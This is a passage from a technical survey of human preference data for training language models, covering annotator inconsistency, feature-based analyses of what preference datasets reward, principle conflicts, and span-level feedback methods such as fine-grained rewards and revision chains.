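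Unstable individual labels can still produce a stable average. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences about ad placement from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring for developers who want to know what people prefer in general, but it doesn't make the label on any one pair more reliable.

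Researchers can also look for inconsistency without repeating questions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking for circular choices. For example, an annotator might prefer sentence A to B and B to C because of grammar, then prefer C to A because C flows better. This check needs at least three responses to the same prompt. Someone who consistently ignores small gaps in accuracy can also make circular choices, so they aren't always a mistake.

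### Do the answers reflect preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. Some people instead form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

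Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses during conversations. In 44 cases, one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple factual answer. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot, typically because reasonable criteria conflicted. For example, a user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on writing a cookbook, and scored it 100 one time and 50 another.

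Those 14 cases are the closest to a mixed pair, but they are a minority, so instability alone is a poor sign that someone faced a trade-off. The 44 cases include only inconsistent scores, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. The paper's overall rate for PRISM doesn't settle that either, because it is 20% in the main analysis and 55% in a robustness check with the same similarity cutoff. An identical reply may also have been worth more or less depending on the surrounding conversation.

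In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each person's ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of these comparisons the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

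To compare annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme, such as child harm or privacy:

ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

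PluriHarms annotators rated the harm of single prompts and didn't choose between two responses, so the 18.6% doesn't estimate how many preference labels would flip. The figure is also uncertain. An appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half do. Seventeen of the 150 prompts would be 11.3%, and the 18.6% may combine both counts.

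A more basic problem with the ratio is that it compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose one annotator gives 100 to every prompt about child harm, while another gives 40 to the mildest and 90 to the worst. The first will usually have the lower ratio, but the second may just be drawing finer distinctions. This could explain why "consistent" annotators seem stricter. Removing annotators with higher ratios might then remove a more lenient point of view along with the careless answers.

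### Noise or information

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they worry that the same data could come from someone with no opinion, or from someone reacting to the wording or order of the options.

Kraus and Kroll say that whether disagreement is an error depends on the task. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone made a mistake. If they are identifying sexist language, disagreement is worth keeping because they have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. The boiling-water pair combines both kinds of task, since whether A's figure is wrong has one right answer, but how much it matters depends on the reader.

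Trying to eliminate disagreement can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who wrote such exact rules for classifying television violence that their annotators agreed very well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

An annotator's inconsistency on mixed pairs can be useful. If the annotator in the boiling-water example chooses A about half the time, her accuracy weight is probably close to 4/3, the point where the two responses tie. Discarding her labels would remove some of the best evidence about her priorities. She might instead be clicking at random, but a developer can check that by repeating some easy pairs. If she is consistent on those and inconsistent only on mixed pairs, she more likely finds the mixed responses nearly equal than clicks at random.

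Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would be consistent when labeling the same pair of responses again, but their disagreement with each other would look like a difference in values when it is partly a difference in how they read the instructions.

### What tools and checking can fix

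Better tools should reduce disagreement caused by missed errors more than disagreement about priorities. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) offers a rough test of this. Its annotators followed a strict protocol that let them use search engines and language models and required them to look up factual claims. The team then relabeled the same pairs using four other methods and measured how often each method's labels matched the original ones.

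| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, plus similar labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Combining people with language models improved on people alone by 6 points for objective pairs but only 1 point for subjective ones. This fits the idea that tools help people find errors but don't determine what they should value.

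Adding similar examples raised agreement on subjective pairs by another 7 points. The examples came with the team's labels, so the models may have learned the team's preferences rather than what users want. The table measures agreement with one team's labels, not agreement between independent annotators. The original labels came from a process that used language models, which favors methods that also use them.

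The hardest mixed pairs may be missing from the data. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any pair for which an annotator couldn't pick a winner.

### What disagreement can establish about mixed pairs

If annotators disagree about a pair and each would make the same choice again, no single ranking of the two responses fits everyone. Repeated labels can show that this is happening, but not that a trade-off caused it, because different readings of the prompt, or a mistake that only some people can spot, would produce the same pattern.

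Agreement doesn't rule out a trade-off either, because annotators may all resolve it the same way.

Researchers need to measure how mixed each pair is to connect disagreement to trade-offs, but few of these studies do. Some datasets already include separate ratings of accuracy, completeness and other attributes from several annotators, which may be enough for a first attempt. A researcher could use these ratings to calculate Shubatt and Yang's ratio for each pair, then test whether people disagree more when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out. The attribute ratings should come from different people than the overall verdicts, to avoid the halo effect.

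## What large preference datasets turn out to reward

Most large preference datasets contain only prompts, pairs of responses and labels, with no separate ratings of accuracy or completeness. Researchers therefore have to work out how the responses differ before they can ask what the labels reward. If they only test a list of likely attributes, such as length or politeness, they will miss any they hadn't thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *What's in My Human Feedback?* by extracting the differences from the responses before using any labels.

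### Finding features in pairs of responses

Movva and colleagues first turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtract response B's embedding from response A's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but a reader can't interpret the numbers.

They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each of these differences from a few components, called features. The network has 32 features per dataset, but only about four are active for a typical pair. This makes each feature more likely to capture one recognizable contrast, such as whether a response uses emojis. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it, negative if B does, and zero if the feature is inactive.

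To name a feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five response pairs with large values for that feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. If these marks don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. They keep about 20 of the 32 features in an average dataset.

The labels come in only at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

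P(A ≻ B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer responses, so any feature common in long responses would otherwise seem popular.

To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a difference in win rates, which is how often A wins when A has more of the feature minus how often A wins when B has more. They shuffle the order of the responses, so an effect of +20 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time.

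This procedure doesn't measure conflicts between features. If the boiling-water pair is labeled "A preferred", the label counts for completeness in one regression and against accuracy in another, but neither regression shows that the two conflicted. The pair would probably not be in the data anyway. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore concern opinions, advice and creative writing more than factual errors.

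### Measurable and expressed preferences

The features come from the responses alone, so a developer can examine them before paying for any labels. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the ways a dataset's responses differ, and "expressed preferences" for the differences that also predict which response annotators choose.

Two datasets with the same instructions can measure different things, because the way a developer generates responses determines which trade-offs annotators can make. Participants in both PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment used one model to write four responses with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether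 they recommend luxury or budget options.

### How well a few features predict the labels

Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets. Four were PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The fifth came from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The sixth contained pairs of Reddit comments in which one got at least twice as many upvotes as the other, and the seventh was the preference data for an open model called Tulu 3.

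For five of the datasets, they compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the full text. Each score is an AUC, the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
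| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

On LMArena, about four named features per pair predict the labels almost as well as the full text does. But 0.716 is a modest score, so many individual labels are hard to predict from either the features or the text.

The features do worst on HH-RLHF, perhaps because the method ignores the prompt. HH-RLHF contains both ordinary and harmful requests, so a refusal is bad in some pairs and good in others. In a related test, adding interactions between prompts and responses improved predictions from the full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) makes the more general point that methods of this kind usually give a feature the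 same weight for every input.

Movva and colleagues also checked the features against reasons that Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the features capture differences people notice, but weaker evidence about why they chose one response over the other. GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

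### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table shows some of the effects, in percentage points and after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
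| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |

At equal length, a response with more formatting wins about 60% of the time on LMArena, and one that refuses wins about 35%. The pairs that score highest on the refusal feature mostly involve sexual or otherwise toxic requests, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF tended to choose the refusal. Many of those annotators were told to judge harmlessness, while LMArena's visitors chose both the question and the criteria, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the two groups had different values.

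Since each dataset has its own features, Movva and colleagues also had a language model mark the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users favored responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them. Pooling these datasets may produce an average that suits none of the groups.

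The researchers used the refusal feature to correct LMArena's labels. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which it was strongest, switched the winner and loser, and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other topics stayed within the margin of error. Switching the labels also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating by 112 points on LMArena's scale.

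The original labels weren't necessarily mistakes, since many visitors presumably wanted the content they asked for. Switching the labels replaces the visitors' trade-off with the developer's, which is reasonable if the developer thinks no other quality can make up for a response being unsafe.

### Starting from reasons for the choice

Another approach is to ask why someone would have chosen the winner. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, did this for 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They told GPT-4o which response the user had preferred and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons. They grouped the 4,469 different phrases it produced into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

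Over 89% of the 4,469 phrases fall into the 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the categories as capturing that share of the variation in preferences between people, but the figure doesn't measure how much people differ or how many labels the categories could predict.

Fifty people also explained other users' choices by selecting from a list of reasons. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" 8.35% of the time. This agreement makes GPT-4o's reasons plausible, but the raters knew which response had won and, like GPT-4o, were guessing at a stranger's motives.

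This method records only the winner's merits, so it doesn't examine conflicts between qualities. If A wins the boiling-water comparison, GPT-4o might list thoroughness, and the data would contain no sign that A was less accurate. If B wins, GPT-4o might list accuracy and not mention the advice B left out. The percentages show how often a quality explains a win well, not how often it beats a competing quality.

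Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask a language model for reasons to choose each option, to capture both sides of a trade-off. They condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and fit a weighted sum. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices. Predictions improved further when participants could correct what the model had inferred from each choice.

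It isn't clear how well this would work for chatbot responses, which the experiments didn't cover. Fifteen dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between these responses, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Long answers may differ in too many ways for a short list of dimensions to capture.

### Starting from principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses by principles that developers wrote. Findeis and colleagues instead start with the labels and look for the list of at most n principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those labels as possible.

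A language model first proposes principles that could explain individual labels, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. The model then applies each principle to every pair, voting for the first response, the second or neither. The researchers usually discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs as too specific, and rank the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones.

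To test whether such a list could describe unusual preferences, the researchers reversed all the labels in the AlpacaEval dataset. With a list derived from half of the data, GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed labels in the other half, up from 34% without it. On the original labels, a list made little difference because GPT-4o's own judgments already agreed with most people's.

Like Movva and colleagues, they found that preferences vary between datasets. A principle favoring neutrality over information agreed with 58% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

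This method doesn't examine conflicts between principles either, because it counts votes for each one separately. When A wins the boiling-water comparison, a principle favoring completeness gets a correct vote and one favoring accuracy gets an incorrect vote, but the totals don't show which principles conflicted. If the finished list contains conflicting principles, the model applying them has to settle the conflict. A list can therefore reproduce the labels partly because that model happens to weigh the principles as people do.

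A later toolkit measures each trait's overall agreement with human choices. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, define

strength = κ × relevance

where κ is the chance-corrected agreement between people's choices and a language model's judgment of which response shows more of the trait. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picks one response. On Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11.

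Formatting can rank above accuracy because responses differ in formatting more often, even if accuracy has more influence when it does differ. Suppose responses differ in accuracy in 20% of pairs, and people choose the more accurate one 78% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, κ is 0.56 and the strength is 0.2 × 0.56, or about 0.11. If responses differ in formatting in 85% of pairs and people choose the more formatted one 60% of the time, κ is only 0.2, but the strength is 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17.

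### Pairs in which principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) singles out cases where principles conflict. It compares annotators to judges, who must use their discretion when legal principles support different rulings. In one example, a chatbot can reply "Take an aspirin", which is more helpful, or "See a doctor", which better follows a principle of referring people to experts.

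They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair followed each principle better, if either did. A pair is a consensus if at least one principle favors one response and none favors the other, and a conflict if principles favor different responses. In the remaining pairs, no principle favors either response. Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF. With a longer list of principles, more pairs would probably be conflicts.

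For every two principles, the researchers calculated how often annotators sided with each one when the two conflicted. They then gave each principle c a priority w, so that the chance of siding with c over c′ is

σ(w_c − w_c′)

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to principles instead of responses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest priorities, though no principle won every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were near the bottom.

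The labels are too noisy for that last result to show that annotators never apply a veto. Even when the principles agreed on a response, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of HH-RLHF pairs. If they departed from a veto equally often, a principle that all of them treated as a veto would win only about 71% of its conflicts.

Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus. Some of these choices may reflect qualities missing from the list, and others may come from GPT-4o's judgments. When DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the same data, they went against the consensus 15.6% and 9.3% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never disagreed with itself.

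The priorities also don't reflect how far apart the responses are, so a slightly more helpful response counts the same as a much more helpful one. And if avoiding racism and rejecting cruelty both favor one response while helpfulness favors the other, each of the first two gets a full win over helpfulness, even if only one of them mattered to the annotator.

### What regression on labels can't show

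An average effect, like a 60–40 split between annotators, can result from very different ways of choosing. LMArena's −31 points for refusals could come from every visitor being somewhat less likely to choose them, or from 31% who always reject them and 69% who don't care. Hosking and colleagues' regression on error types can't distinguish between such possibilities either.

Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much individuals differ. On average, annotators strongly disliked prose in place of lists, an effect of −48 points, but an estimated 18% prefer prose, so the average effect has the wrong sign for them. Individual estimates help, but they still average over many choices and don't show how a person made any one of them.

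When features tend to occur together, the measured effect of one can also reflect the effect of another. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability had an effect of −34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got advice on renting or buying second-hand. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, but in the regression this appears as an effect of sustainability.

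A feature can seem to influence preferences even if annotators ignore it. Suppose annotators choose the more complete response 90% of the time and ignore headings, but the more complete response also has more headings in 80% of pairs. The response with more headings then wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and loses 26%, an apparent effect of 48 points. A regression that included both features could separate their effects, but only if someone had measured completeness.

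Useful detail takes words, so comparing responses of equal length removes some of the value of thoroughness along with any preference for length itself. The remaining effects also seem hard to interpret. In the Reddit results, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote has an effect of +29 points, while one described as detailed, multi-sentence responses with explanations has an effect of −10.

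A weighted sum can also make a veto look like a mild preference. Suppose annotators reject any response with a serious error but otherwise ignore accuracy. In 10% of pairs, exactly one response has a serious error, and it always loses. In the other 90%, the more accurate response wins half the time. Overall, the more accurate response wins 55% of the time and loses 45%. A developer might wrongly conclude from this small gap that a modest gain in style could make up for any error, even the serious ones these annotators always reject.

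More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this if the analysis starts by subtracting one response from the other, because the difference doesn't show whether either response fell below a minimum standard. When Movva and colleagues gave a logistic regression both embeddings instead of their difference, it predicted labels less well. That doesn't rule out a veto, because the regression was still a weighted sum.

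Evidence for such rules may be found in the labels that go against a general trend. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applies a version of Movva and colleagues' method to individual pairs and tentatively finds that reward models tend to memorize pairs whose labels contradict common patterns. Some of these labels will be mistakes, and others could come from annotators who usually favor fuller, better-formatted answers but rejected one because of a serious fault.

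Separate attribute ratings for each response would let a researcher check more directly whether extra completeness raises a response's chance of winning by less when that response contains a serious error. If completeness makes no difference in those cases, annotators are probably treating the error as a veto.

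## Feedback that marks the good and bad parts

A developer can collect feedback on each part of a response from the start, rather than infer the good and bad parts from finished datasets. For the boiling-water pair, an annotator could highlight A's wrong figure and note that B leaves out the cooking advice. These marks show what is wrong with each response but not how much each fault matters, so someone still has to choose an aggregation rule before a model can learn from them.

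### Three types of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their models answered factual questions in a few sentences, using Wikipedia passages that came with each question. The researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 example answers. Annotators then marked three types of error in its answers to about 2,850 other training questions.

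| Type of error | Unit of feedback | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| False or unverifiable claim | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so the researchers recorded only whether each unit contained an error. The agreement percentages aren't corrected for chance. Annotators called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The 85% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

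The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The first two give a unit +1 if it looks clean and −1 if it doesn't, and the third scores the completeness of the whole answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its reward for token t is

r_t = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼₖ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log( P_θ(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) )

Here Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score of unit j for error type k, and wₖ is the weight of that type. Tⱼₖ is the last token of the unit, and 1(t = Tⱼₖ) is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so the model gets each score as soon as the unit ends. The last term, where a_t is the token and s_t is the text before it, penalizes the model for drifting from P_init, its starting version. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

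The paper's example is an answer about water at high altitude that begins with a sentence marked as false and continues with a correct explanation. The false sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error, a net of −0.2. The correct sentence gets 0.8, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. Under ordinary preference training, the same answer gets a single reward of −0.35 at the end, which also penalizes the correct sentence.

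### Reward in the right place

A second experiment, on toxic language, comes closer to isolating the benefit of placing the reward correctly. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with scores from Perspective, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. One version got a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other got a reward after every sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

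When these sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the difference between the starting and final toxicity. Both versions therefore reward the same total, apart from a constant, but at different times. The researchers measured the toxicity of the most toxic of four outputs for each prompt and averaged it across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The model also learned faster with sentence rewards.

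This is good evidence that location matters, although the researchers tuned some training settings separately for the two versions and used Perspective for both the reward and the final grade. It doesn't show that people can locate faults well enough to produce the same benefit.

For question answering, the researchers compared their method with standard RLHF trained on preference labels from the same annotators. On 200 test questions, annotators found the answers from the model trained on marks more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. That model also made fewer errors of the other two types. Preference training had reduced factual errors but increased irrelevant and repetitive text.

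The overall verdict was much closer. Annotators preferred the model trained on marks in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other model in 24.5% (49), and called the remaining 45% ties. Chance could easily produce a gap this small. Still, preference training optimizes directly for the overall verdict, so even a draw is a respectable result for marks.

The reward model trained on overall preferences predicted the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness reward model picked the more complete answer in 70.9%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that overall judgments are more ambiguous than judgments of one kind of fault.

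But the two models learned from different kinds of label. The preference model was trained on 14,981 direct human choices. The completeness model was trained on 6,821 pairs that the researchers built automatically, by comparing the source sentences behind each answer with those behind an annotator's corrected answer. A fixed procedure produces more consistent labels than people do, which may explain some of the 14-point gap.

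### Changing the weights changes the model

Separate reward models let a developer change a trade-off without collecting new labels. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts and completeness fixed and tried three weights for relevance. In the table, the relevance and fact columns give the share of units that the reward models classified as error-free, and the completeness column gives an average score with no natural scale.

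| Relevance weight | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

A modest change in one weight made answers almost 50% longer. It also improved factual accuracy, apparently because the model copied more from the passages when digressions were penalized less.

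Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 and the answers became repetitive. Without the fact model, answers became short, direct and often wrong. For example, its answer to a question about the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia* was about $2 billion, but in the source passage that is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

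The researchers chose their standard weights by trying a range of values and keeping a set with which all three rewards rose during training. This is a sensible engineering criterion, but it isn't based on the annotators' judgments, since they never said how many irrelevant clauses were as bad as one false sentence.

### Liked and disliked passages

Marks can also supply new preference pairs. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected marks and overall choices on the same pairs of responses. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant and business reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each question twice.

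Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers. For each highlight, they ticked reasons such as "factually wrong" or "too wordy" from a list, and could add their own. The researchers had built the list from free-text comments by three other annotators in a pilot study. Annotators could like and dislike the same passage, for instance if the content was good but the style was poor. Finally, they reviewed their marks and chose the better answer, declaring a tie only in exceptional cases.

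Across 277 responses, annotators highlighted 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked, an average of 4.7 dislikes and 0.5 likes per response. The gap may be partly because faults are easier to point to, so a response with few likes isn't necessarily a bad one.

All four annotators marked the same 100 items, which let the researchers measure agreement. Agreement was moderate on the overall choice (kappa 0.47) but negligible on exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues note that annotators didn't have to mark every fault. One might highlight a wrong figure and another a dull introduction, and each might accept the other's mark if asked.

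That explanation is plausible, but it limits what we can infer from an unmarked passage. If an annotator doesn't highlight A's boiling point, she may have checked it, missed the error, or decided that other faults deserved more attention. The study's annotators weren't asked to review each other's marks, so we can't use its results to separate differences in attention from real disagreement.

### Turning marks into revisions

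CH-Wang and colleagues gave Llama the original answer, one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document. They told it to fix one disliked passage at a time, from the start of the answer to the end. If a* is the final version, the result is a chain:

a⁰ → a¹ → a² → … → a*

Each revision becomes the winner in a preference pair with the version before it. For the boiling-water pair, an annotator might mark A's wrong figure, and Llama would then rewrite A with the right one. The new pair has a clear winner, and the difference between its two responses is the fault the annotator marked.

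The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pair. People then made 263 comparisons of the models' answers to 40 new questions. The table gives Elo ratings, with 95% confidence intervals for each model's difference from the best one.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Difference from best | Elo, AI judge | Difference from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
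| Final revisions as examples to imitate | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Overall choices between two answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| Original answer and first revision | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Original answer and final revision | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Every step, sampled down to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
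| Every step, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – | 1629 | – |

The 169-point gap between the best model and the one trained on overall choices implies that people would prefer the best model's answer about 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so it barely excludes a tie at 50%. The gap was larger and much clearer in the AI judge's 2,898 comparisons.

The comparison favors revisions in ways that have nothing to do with marking. Before learning from pairs, the models trained on revisions had an extra round of training in which they imitated the final revisions. The model trained on overall choices did not. That round achieved nothing alone (1377 against 1383), but it could have made the later training more effective. The researchers also picked the best of several training methods for each kind of data, and the winner was DPO for overall choices and a variant for revisions. (DPO can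 break down on pairs that are nearly identical.)

Rewriting also adds information, which is a bigger complication. When an annotator ticks "lacks depth or useful detail", Llama, which has the source document, supplies the detail. It can also edit outside the marked passage. The model trained on overall choices learns only from first drafts. A fairer test of the marks would include a model trained on revisions that Llama made without any human feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't yet tried using feedback from a model, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the annotators.

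The researchers note that an intermediate revision could be worse than the original if its style or aims have become inconsistent. They also have no estimate of how much better each version is than the last.

Even with perfect revisions, the labels would give no information about trade-offs, because a good revision is better than the original in every respect. A model can learn from such a pair that correct figures are better than wrong ones, but not whether to risk a wrong figure to give useful cooking advice.

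### Correcting the wrong words

Annotators can also write corrections. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to fix false statements in a model's descriptions of images. The dataset contains about 1,400 corrected responses, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. The most common errors were about which objects were in the image, their positions and their number.

A corrected answer keeps most of the original wording, so a model has fewer incidental differences, such as length or style, to mistake for the reason it won. The researchers also gave the corrected words extra weight. Standard DPO uses the log-probability of the whole response, which they replaced with

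score(y) = (1/N) [ Σ_unchanged log p + γ Σ_corrected log p ]

where p is the probability of each token given the text before it, γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If 5 tokens in a 65-token response are corrections, they supply 8% of the weight in an ordinary average and 29% in this one.

The share of responses containing a false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5% on a test with 146 items. In the paper's further tests, the corrections accounted for only part of this drop.

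| Training | Responses with a false statement |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% |
| Extra training on a standard set of questions about images | 65.1% |
| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
| The same, with extra weight on corrected words | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came from the extra question-answering data. The corrections added 7.6 points, and weighting them more heavily added 2 points, or about three responses in this small test.

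Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 whole-response preferences from another project. They report that just 200 of their own corrections reduced false statements about as much. But the two datasets came from different projects, so they differed in more than the form of the feedback.

### When finer feedback doesn't help

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that detailed feedback didn't produce better reward models for image generators, though they had expected it to. They used about 5,000 generated images, each rated for satisfaction by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum.

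The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the 12-attribute model did. When people compared each model's top-rated image from a set of new images, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time, preferred the 12-attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure 49.5% of the time. They were even less sure when judging most of the attributes separately.

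The attribute scores came from AI models, so they may not have matched what people saw. To test whether the method could work at all, Collins and colleagues generated labels from a known rule, a short decision tree that classified each image as good or bad using the AI scores for whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic.

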